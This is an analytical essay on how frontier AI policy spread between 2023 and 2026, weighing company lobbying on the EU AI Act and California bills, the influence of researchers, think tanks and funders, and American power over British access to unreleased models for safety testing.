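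Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, compiled 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a light touch. Birhane and colleagues regard capture as an emergency, but they say their study does not measure how much of it occurs. Their findings suggest that much of the industry's public argument was against rules during the months when institutes and commitments were spreading. This is more consistent with companies blocking policies than with companies supplying new ones.

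### Resistance in Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI began lobbying in Brussels before the public had heard of ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent European officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act, which might then have treated general-purpose models as high-risk. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) quotes the paper's central claim: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system." Microsoft and Google had already argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky task rather than on those that build the underlying model. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed the paper while Altman was publicly calling for stronger guardrails.

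The two positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Altman had told senators that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do in 2023, so he could consistently believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors might not be. This view was also convenient for OpenAI, because licensing would put the strictest duties on products it was not yet selling.

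The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not classify general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it gave the makers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that OpenAI's lobbying succeeded and that the company had encouraged the separate category for foundation models. Sarah Chander of the advocacy group European Digital Rights said the company "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported. But Microsoft, Google and some officials had wanted the same thing, so OpenAI's part in the outcome is uncertain.

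Companies also tried more direct pressure. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the warning, according to Inquirer Technology's *OpenAI Lobbied For Weaker AI Regulations*. The French start-up Mistral had an advocate in Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned, independently of each other, his lobbying for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. Another described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties on foundation models.

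The final Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with partial relief for open-source models, and further duties on providers of models above its compute threshold. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Mistral had all tried to avoid or narrow this kind of rule, but could not block it despite their access, their expertise and the support of three large governments. This is the clearest evidence against the view that frontier AI policy is simply what the companies wanted, though they probably made the Act milder than it would otherwise have been.

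In California the companies disagreed openly. SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed new state regulator. After Wiener accepted many of them, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only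 the largest models, regardless of how they were used.

A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder California law built around published safety frameworks, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI neither endorsed nor opposed the bill, but asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is a rare documented case of a company trying to carry a policy from one jurisdiction to another. A firm that sells the same model everywhere has an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman in 2023, had predicted that companies would not want to train a different model for each of 190 countries.

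OpenAI's own position had changed in the meantime. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he urged lawmakers to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. By then a new administration was in office and Washington was far less interested in safety rules. Altman may have changed his mind about the risks or about what government could usefully do. He may also have told each set of politicians roughly what it was ready to hear, in which case the politicians were setting the company's agenda.

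### The argument over pacing in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. At the end of the month their companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that left them to police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

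In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training runs. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

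A credible theory supports Sacks's charge. A rule that requires assessments and resident evaluators costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, and Anthropic already employs people to do much of this work. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new costs and make competitors meet the same standard. On this reading, Amodei is asking the government to require practices that Anthropic already uses to promote itself.

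People who take the warning at face value can point out that the plan's harshest provisions would fall on the leading companies. A power to block dangerous training would most affect the companies with the most capable models, and a compulsory wait would give slower rivals time to catch up. Their view also has some historical support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. The backing of rival chief executives is weaker evidence than it seems, because in September they supported a call for a slowdown, before Amodei had published the detailed plan.

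The plan cannot strictly be called regulatory capture yet, because no legislature has passed it and there is no outcome to compare with the public interest. Wei and colleagues warn against accusations of capture while a debate continues, and note that companies and investors sometimes make them for their own benefit. Sacks also had a stake, because he had just praised the self-policing that Amodei wanted to replace.

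What the companies say in private would be better evidence of their motives. The 2022 paper to European officials was informative because OpenAI had not written it for the public, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less keen in private. Draft amendments sent to congressional staff would show whether Anthropic defends the costly parts of its plan or quietly trades them away. Its position on small developers would also be useful evidence, because a company that wanted to keep competitors out would resist exempting them. Altman, by contrast, asked in 2023 that the pressure fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

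Anthropic could also adopt the waiting period on its own. If it did, and lost sales or its lead over competitors as a result, self-interest would become a poor explanation for its support. If it did not, that would be little evidence of self-interest, because a company that fears being overtaken has an honest reason to want a law that binds everyone. Anthropic's prospectus said its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports, but this is weaker evidence of sincere concern than it looks, because companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. The support for SB 1047 in 2024 from employees at OpenAI, Google and Meta is stronger evidence, because they were publicly contradicting their employers.

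## The case that researchers, think tanks and funders supplied the ideas

A small group of researchers in Britain and North America, some of whom worked for the companies, had for some time been discussing much of what executives told governments in 2023. The first argument for crediting these researchers is how quickly British policy changed. In March 2023, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, the British government said in a white paper that it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. By November the same government was opening an institute to test them. Ministers could hardly have worked out a new policy from nothing in eight months, the argument goes, so they must have adopted one that somebody had already prepared.

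Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, is open about working this way. She advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and recommends preparing "blueprints for regulation that isn't politically tractable today", so they are ready when an incident or a startling new capability makes politicians care. She wrote this after interest in AI safety slumped in 2025, but it also fits 2023, when ChatGPT made politicians care and the people with drafts to offer often shared employers, funders and co-authors.

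### What an epistemic community does

Haas (1992) gave the standard account of epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise and international policy. Members of these communities share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problems they work on, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project to which they apply their knowledge. They can come from different disciplines.

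Experts gain influence when officials face an unfamiliar technical problem and need help interpreting it, because they can't tell which facts matter or even what their own country's interests are. If some of those experts then take jobs in ministries or international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem becomes part of how those bodies work. Ideas can cross borders because experts in several countries give the same advice, or because one government that the experts have convinced persuades others. So the network didn't need members in Tokyo if the British government could persuade Japanese officials, and expert influence and official diplomacy can both help explain how an idea spread.

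Haas acknowledged that how far states follow expert advice still depends heavily on the distribution of power between them. In the same journal issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped design the economic order after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the centre of political conflict.

Haas proposed testing such claims by identifying a community's members and shared beliefs, tracing what they did, and comparing policymakers before and after the experts became active, or in countries with and without active experts. Applying this method to 2023 means tracing how documents, people and money moved.

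### "Frontier AI Regulation"

The most useful document was *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that governments needed a process for writing safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing (such as registration and reporting duties), and a means of making companies comply. They also suggested that, as initial standards, developers should assess a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards.

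Their options for compliance ranged from voluntary certification, through fines, to requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, or even to develop one. They were cautious about licences, which they thought might burden developers of 2023's models out of proportion to the risk. In an appendix they discussed which models a law should cover, but made no definite recommendation. They suggested that one simple approach would be to include any foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". That threshold might have to fall over time, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute.

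The paper had 24 authors. Eight of them listed an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI. The others came mostly from think tanks and universities, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, Cambridge and Harvard, and two were from a law firm. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The listed authors did not necessarily endorse every claim, and they disagreed about how to define frontier AI.

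This list makes it hard to separate the researchers' influence from the companies'. When Sam Altman suggested a compute threshold to senators in May 2023, several of his staff were probably already working on the paper that offered one as an example in July. The paper also drew on that Senate hearing, citing it in its discussion of licensing. Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules informed by private-sector expertise could favour industry.

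The reporting duty and the figure both match those in Biden's executive order of October 2023, though a shared round number is only weak evidence of copying. According to Lawfare, the order used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require the reports.

The paper does not, however, propose a safety institute. It calls on governments to invest in testing but leaves open which new or existing agency should take charge.

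### A laboratory called Sentinel

A month earlier, a British report, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), had come much closer to describing such a body. It called for a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to "test, understand and control safe AI". Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023) wrote the text, and Tony Blair's institute published it on 13 June. Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, put their names to it.

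Sentinel would develop ways to examine advanced models, and would decide which tests to use and which to keep secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. It would follow frontier AI closely enough to advise governments, without advancing it. A technical expert, perhaps the head of a leading company's laboratory, would run it with unusual freedom over hiring and spending. Companies could pledge to hand over their code, or the law could eventually require them to. In the long run, Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency.

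The report also recommended that the head of the taskforce the government had set up that spring should answer directly to the prime minister. It called the taskforce's £100 million in funding too little, at less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget.

The institute that Britain made out of the taskforce later that year closely resembles Sentinel, but the report may not have inspired it. Rishi Sunak's government turned the taskforce towards safety in the same month the report came out, so officials may well have been planning the change already. In that case, Blair and Hague gave them political cover more than a new idea.

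| Proposal in 2023 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report to government on very large models | Anderljung and colleagues | In Biden's order from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025 |
| A compute line, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an example | Anderljung and colleagues | The same figure appears in Biden's order and in California's 2025 law |
| Outside experts examine models | Both documents | The British and American institutes test models, with the companies' consent |
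| A state laboratory for AI safety | Blair and Hague | Britain launched its institute in November 2023 |
| A network of international collaborators | Blair and Hague | Ten governments launched one in November 2024 |
| A possible legal duty to give the laboratory a model's code | Blair and Hague | Britain did not adopt it |
| Licences for releasing or developing frontier models | Anderljung and colleagues, as an option | Neither Britain nor the US passed a licensing law |

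The proposals that survived were mostly requests for companies to share information or accept help with testing. Proposals that would have let a government stop a company did not survive, despite support from influential experts. If the companies had been choosing, they would presumably have picked much the same proposals.

### People and money

Researchers also went to work for the new institutes. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, joined the American one in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, went to the British one. In 2018, while at OpenAI, the two had written a paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) treated Christiano's appointment as part of an "infiltration" by effective altruists, members of a movement that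 tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. It is a hostile opinion piece that criticizes Christiano's beliefs rather than anything he did in office. Both governments had announced their institutes before these appointments, so neither man's arrival can explain why the institutes exist, but the two could have influenced the choice of tests.

The best account of the funding is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023. It focuses on Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and since renamed Coefficient Giving. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of what became the Horizon fellows, people with technical knowledge whose salaries a non-profit pays while they work in government or at think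 tanks. By autumn 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for the three senators leading on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to license AI companies. Others were in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

Think tanks received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation, an older think tank with close ties to government, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on AI risks and $10 million in May for biosecurity. It had already given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised that month's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

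Jason Matheny connects several of these bodies. He was CSET's founding director, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and then became RAND's chief executive. In September 2023 he also joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. According to government records the Washington Examiner obtained for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy while at the White House. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. The arrangement shows how people in a network can fill posts with others they know, but it was not a case of a foundation paying a White House official. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff.

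The grants and jobs are well documented, but the fellows' effect on policy is not. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and several other offices said that their fellows worked under senior staff. A grant also does not show that the foundation bought anyone's opinion because, as the Washington Examiner points out, donors often pick people who already agree with them. Even then, money can matter, because it affects which of the people who hold a view can afford to work on it full time.

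### RAND and the executive order

RAND's role in Biden's order comes closest to direct evidence that a think tank wrote policy. A Republican letter to Matheny from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) sets out the claims. Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped with it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting requirements for large models.

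DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) and the committee's letter both rely on Politico's December story for the extent of RAND's role in the drafting, so they count as one source on that point. The letter is also a partisan document that accuses the administration of using AI rules to censor speech.

The letter's one original argument concerns Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher. He made six policy recommendations to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023, and according to the letter, all six appeared in the order six weeks later. But if Alstott was helping with the draft at the time, he may have been recommending what he already knew the White House planned to do. The overlap confirms that RAND and the White House had similar ideas, but not which of them came up with them first.

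RAND's help with the order is documented, as is the fact that the order's contents suited RAND, but it is an inference that the order would have been different without RAND. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* credits Bruce Reed, a veteran Democratic policy adviser, with leading the order's creation, and traces its approach partly to his and Biden's long-standing distrust of large technology companies. An official who already had firm views could have used RAND's text to save time.

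A better-documented attempt at influence failed. In April 2023 Alstott circulated by email a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND confirmed the email to Politico. Matheny argued for licensing before a House committee, Altman argued for it in the Senate, and Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley included it in a legislative framework. Congress never passed the proposal, despite this support and the money behind it.

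### When experts succeed

Research on when experts persuade governments helps explain why some proposals got through and others did not. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, argues that the more united a community of experts is, the more it will achieve. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, lists five conditions from Cross's work under which experts do best: the problem is uncertain and prominent; they have access to decision-makers; the field has "policy field coherence" (respected quantitative data, and goals that suit existing institutions); the decision is at an early or technical stage; and they are more credible and united than their competitors.

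In 2023, governments were uncertain about AI and the issue was prominent. Blair and Hague complained that the government's advisers had failed to notice large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. Advocates of AI safety also had good access to government. Ian Hogarth, who had publicly argued for slowing the race to build human-level AI, was running the British taskforce, and Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House.

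Policy field coherence was less consistent. Companies can measure compute and laws can specify it, but tests for dangerous capabilities were immature, and Anderljung and colleagues admitted that nobody had a robust, comprehensive set. After Biden's order, members of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the American institute, to question its plans for research grants. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that the members cited a RAND biosecurity study as an example of work without academic peer review. *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), from Data & Society, a research group that studies technology's social effects, also described safety methods as contested and lacking scientific validity. This weakness may have helped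 the institutes, because a government that can't yet test models has a good reason to set up a laboratory but a poor basis for refusing anyone a licence.

The ideas that succeeded differed from those that failed most in the stage of the decision. Biden could sign an order and Sunak could convert a taskforce without a vote, and officials settled the details among themselves. Licensing needed approval from Congress, where companies, parties and committees could all influence the outcome. This fits Ikenberry's finding about experts and political conflict.

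The network was less united than its critics supposed. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, whom Anderljung and colleagues thanked for comments, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals addressed to the Bletchley summit, starts from the same fear of extinction but rejects much of what the others wanted. It calls for an international ban on training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, except inside a single multinational laboratory. It also dismisses companies' own scaling policies, the forerunners of the safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul, because under them a system counts as safe until a test shows otherwise. The measures that governments took up in 2023 were among the mildest this group proposed.

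Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, predicted in 2020 that the experts' opportunity would shrink as the subject became political. It had shrunk by the Paris summit of February 2025, where Whittlestone recalls the American vice-president, JD Vance, saying he had not come to talk about AI safety. The experts lost influence even though they still had their expertise and much of their funding, so their influence depended on whether governments wanted the ideas they supplied.

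### Did one school crowd out the others?

Critics of the network accept that it had influence but object to how it used that influence. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pass one law on AI and then stop paying attention. If that law dealt with hypothetical disasters, it would not help the people existing systems were already harming.

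They also suspected that the focus was convenient for AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Raji thought licences would entrench the few firms able to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that rules for frontier models would burden those firms and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from his stake, and transferred the stake to his charity in 2025.

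Defenders of the fellowships say that expertise was scarce, and supporters and critics alike told Politico that the network had grown because so few staff in Washington understood the technology. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said he would prefer government offices to have permanent experts of their own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. The shortage explains well why senators took the fellows, but not why so much of the available money came from a foundation with one particular worry. It is reasonable to conclude that other funders should have paid for more people.

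The defence that funding was disclosed is about half right. Open Philanthropy listed its grants and Horizon put its fellows' backgrounds on its website, which let reporters trace the connections. But David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon obscured where the money came from. Alstott also asked recipients of his licensing plan to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan was unfinished.

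Defenders can also say that events have proved the researchers right. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues conceded that no existing model seemed to have the capabilities they feared. By late 2026 Britain and Canada had agreed to share AI warnings through intelligence channels, and Britain's own institute saw no proof that current safety methods would work on stronger systems. Venkatasubramanian's description of such worries as "speculative science fiction" is harder to defend now. Raji's main point still holds, though, because governments can neglect biased or intrusive systems whether or not a forecast about other systems comes true.

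Whether governments neglected AI's present harms depends on the country. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mentions fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs in its opening lines, before national security, and it gave agencies work on many of these. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law against AI bias while Biden was in office, so it is hard to say that one displaced the other. The charge of neglect is stronger in Britain, where a Lords committee's proposed summit on AI ethics became a summit on frontier risks.

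### The International AI Safety Report

This quarrel was partly over whose evidence should count. Governments tried to broaden that evidence by launching the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley, with Yoshua Bengio as its chair. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025.

In Haas's terms, the report is meant to give a much larger group the same beliefs about causes and standards of evidence, while leaving values and policy to governments. The panel of national representatives that advises Bengio includes members from many countries that had no part in the 2023 debates. The full edition discusses bias, privacy, copyright and jobs as well as biological weapons and loss of control, so it covers much of what Raji and Venkatasubramanian said policymakers were ignoring. It also sets out where experts disagree, and recommends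 no policies.

The panel makes it harder for one group to present its view as settled science, because members can object to a draft, though they can't veto it. A sceptic could still see the panel as the old network with more members, since the report relies on British support and Bengio had already warned that people could lose control of AI systems within "as little as a few years".

The report can't have been the source of the policies that spread in 2023, because the American and British institutes, Biden's order and the EU's compute threshold all came before the interim version. It could have influenced governments that acted later. The report makes no recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to keep supporting it, but also means that a minister alarmed by the report still has to get a policy from somebody else.

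## The case that market size, rivalry and American power decided what was adopted

By 2023, researchers, companies and think tanks had proposed AI policies ranging from voluntary promises to a ban on large training runs. Officials in every capital could read the same papers, so the supply of ideas can't explain why the EU passed a binding law while Britain built an institute that tests models only when companies agree. According to the fourth explanation, each government adopted what it could, given how badly companies wanted to sell in its market and how far it relied on American firms and the American state.

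The EU could threaten to close a market of about 450 million people. The United States was home to most of the leading developers, so its officials could get companies to do what they wanted by sending a letter. Britain had neither advantage and needed the companies' goodwill. On this view, institutes and voluntary commitments spread widely because they demanded little of companies and the US government did not object to them. The experts and summits of 2023 only added them to the options governments considered.

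### The Brussels effect in two forms

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules beyond its borders without negotiating them. In its *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because that costs less than keeping two versions of a product. In its *de jure* form, other states copy EU law, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply and want their domestic competitors to bear the same costs. Bradford expects the effect where the EU has a large market, strict rules and the capacity to enforce them, where the regulated activity can't move elsewhere, and where making separate versions of the product for different markets is expensive.

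Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. A developer trains a model once, so an EU duty to test it during development also benefits customers outside the EU. But the developer can easily release the finished model in one country and not in another. EU rules should therefore affect how companies build models more than where they sell them.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a few months before ChatGPT appeared. They tentatively concluded that both forms were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the *de facto* form was especially likely among large American technology companies with systems that the Act would classify as high-risk, such as software for sorting job applicants.

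That prediction is still hard to judge, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The evidence on general-purpose models is better but mixed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and OpenAI asked California to accept a signature as proof of compliance, much as the theory predicts. But the same companies had promised safety frameworks at Seoul before the Act entered into force, so the EU is only partly responsible for what they now do worldwide.

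Outside Europe, South Korea passed a broad AI law, but the clearest legal copying started in California. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical to California's SB 53, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, and legislators in seven other states have introduced bills that borrow language from the two laws. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is the figure from Biden's order, not the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung were writing about Brussels, but an explanation based on power still fits California, since many of the developers have their headquarters there.

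### Britain between two larger powers

Governments also compete to be the place where companies build AI, which is a reason to promise light rules, or the place where people write the standards and run the tests. Britain has tried to be both since 2023. It has no vote on EU law, and its ministers want American investment.

A testing institute suited this position because it would not drive companies away and it gave Britain an expertise that larger powers lacked. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the cluster of think tanks and testing firms around the institute and the Bletchley summit with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, though some of those firms would surely exist without either. The institute also helped Britain diplomatically. After it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology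 secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its work. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (ARY News, 2026) reports that Britain would cooperate with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada.

Competition explains why Britain wanted such a body better than it explains what the body does. A government that only wanted to attract laboratories could have promised not to regulate them instead of paying for the body.

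### The 2026 dispute over British access

The institute's expertise depended on seeing American models early, and in 2026 the Trump administration showed that it could prevent this. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily separate them by nationality. The American rule therefore applied to everybody, by the same logic that spreads EU rules through the Brussels effect.

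Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sought an exemption for Britain. A source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Anthropic's customers eventually regained access. Later in June, the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

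The dispute over testing began at the start of September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. On 9 September, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) relayed a Financial Times story that the company had bypassed the British institute for the first time. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not received the model but said that it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

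On 24 September, two days after Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The administration official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, but also said it was "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Politico got no comment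 from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet heard back from the White House.

The official described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model", yet the British had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release three weeks earlier. American agencies may have tested that model first, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied. It is unclear why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House's instruction prompted the decision. But the press knew of the decision two weeks before it knew of the request, and none of these reports dates the request. Anthropic may have received it privately before then, or may have held the model back out of caution after the summer's export ban.

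On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that Britain would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The public evidence for the reversal, and for Narayan's part in it, therefore comes mostly from one newspaper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, but 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer.

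Narayan's lobbying may have worked, but the administration was also changing its mind more generally. On 9 October its new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. Britain made no obvious public concession. Narayan was due to say in a speech on 12 October that the laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter reporting of AI-related security breaches. Britain may have made a concession privately, since Darren Jones already suspected that it was staying out of the Norwegian and Finnish initiative to protect its access.

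American officials also had their own reasons to give way. The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and evaluators in the United States use its testing software. The United States benefits from an ally that finds flaws in American products at its own expense, which gives Britain some influence, though much less than Washington has.

The dispute exposed a weakness in any safety regime that tests models built in another country. The White House apparently needed only a request this time, whereas in June it had used a legal order. A British law requiring tests would be of limited help. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold for early access with the EU's AI Act, which openly gives the AI Office power to request information and evaluate general-purpose models. But the Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. Anthropic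 at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a similar British law would probably not have covered it. If Washington forbade a company to share a model that foreign law required it to share, the company would have to leave that market.

A foreign regulator can therefore keep an untested model off its own market, but it can't guarantee that it sees the most dangerous models first. Someone can use a model in one country to attack computers in another, so a government that wants warning of such attacks needs access to models that aren't sold to its citizens.

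### American pressure on foreign rules

The US government has also tried to influence what other governments enact. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations hurt American companies. That June, Canada dropped its tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The dispute was about a tax, not AI safety, but it showed other governments that the US could use trade to retaliate against their digital policies.

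In the same month the Commerce Department renamed the American safety institute and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Biden administration had set up the institute to work with foreign testers, and its staff now also had to oppose some of what those testers' governments might do. The two jobs can coexist, and the German Marshall Fund points out that the United States stayed in the international network of institutes, which has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". But foreign officials now have reason to wonder which job their American colleagues are doing. By November 2026 the White House had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

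American pressure has worked less well against the EU, which kept its AI Act. Brussels proposed delaying parts of the law, but large European companies had also asked for a delay, so American threats are at most a partial explanation.

### Can power explain the content?

American power most persuasively explains why some policies stopped or stalled. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that British ministers had delayed an AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. The bill would probably have required companies to submit large models to the institute for testing, which the institute had no legal power to demand in September 2026. American preferences can account for a weaker institute, a later bill and a few weeks without access.

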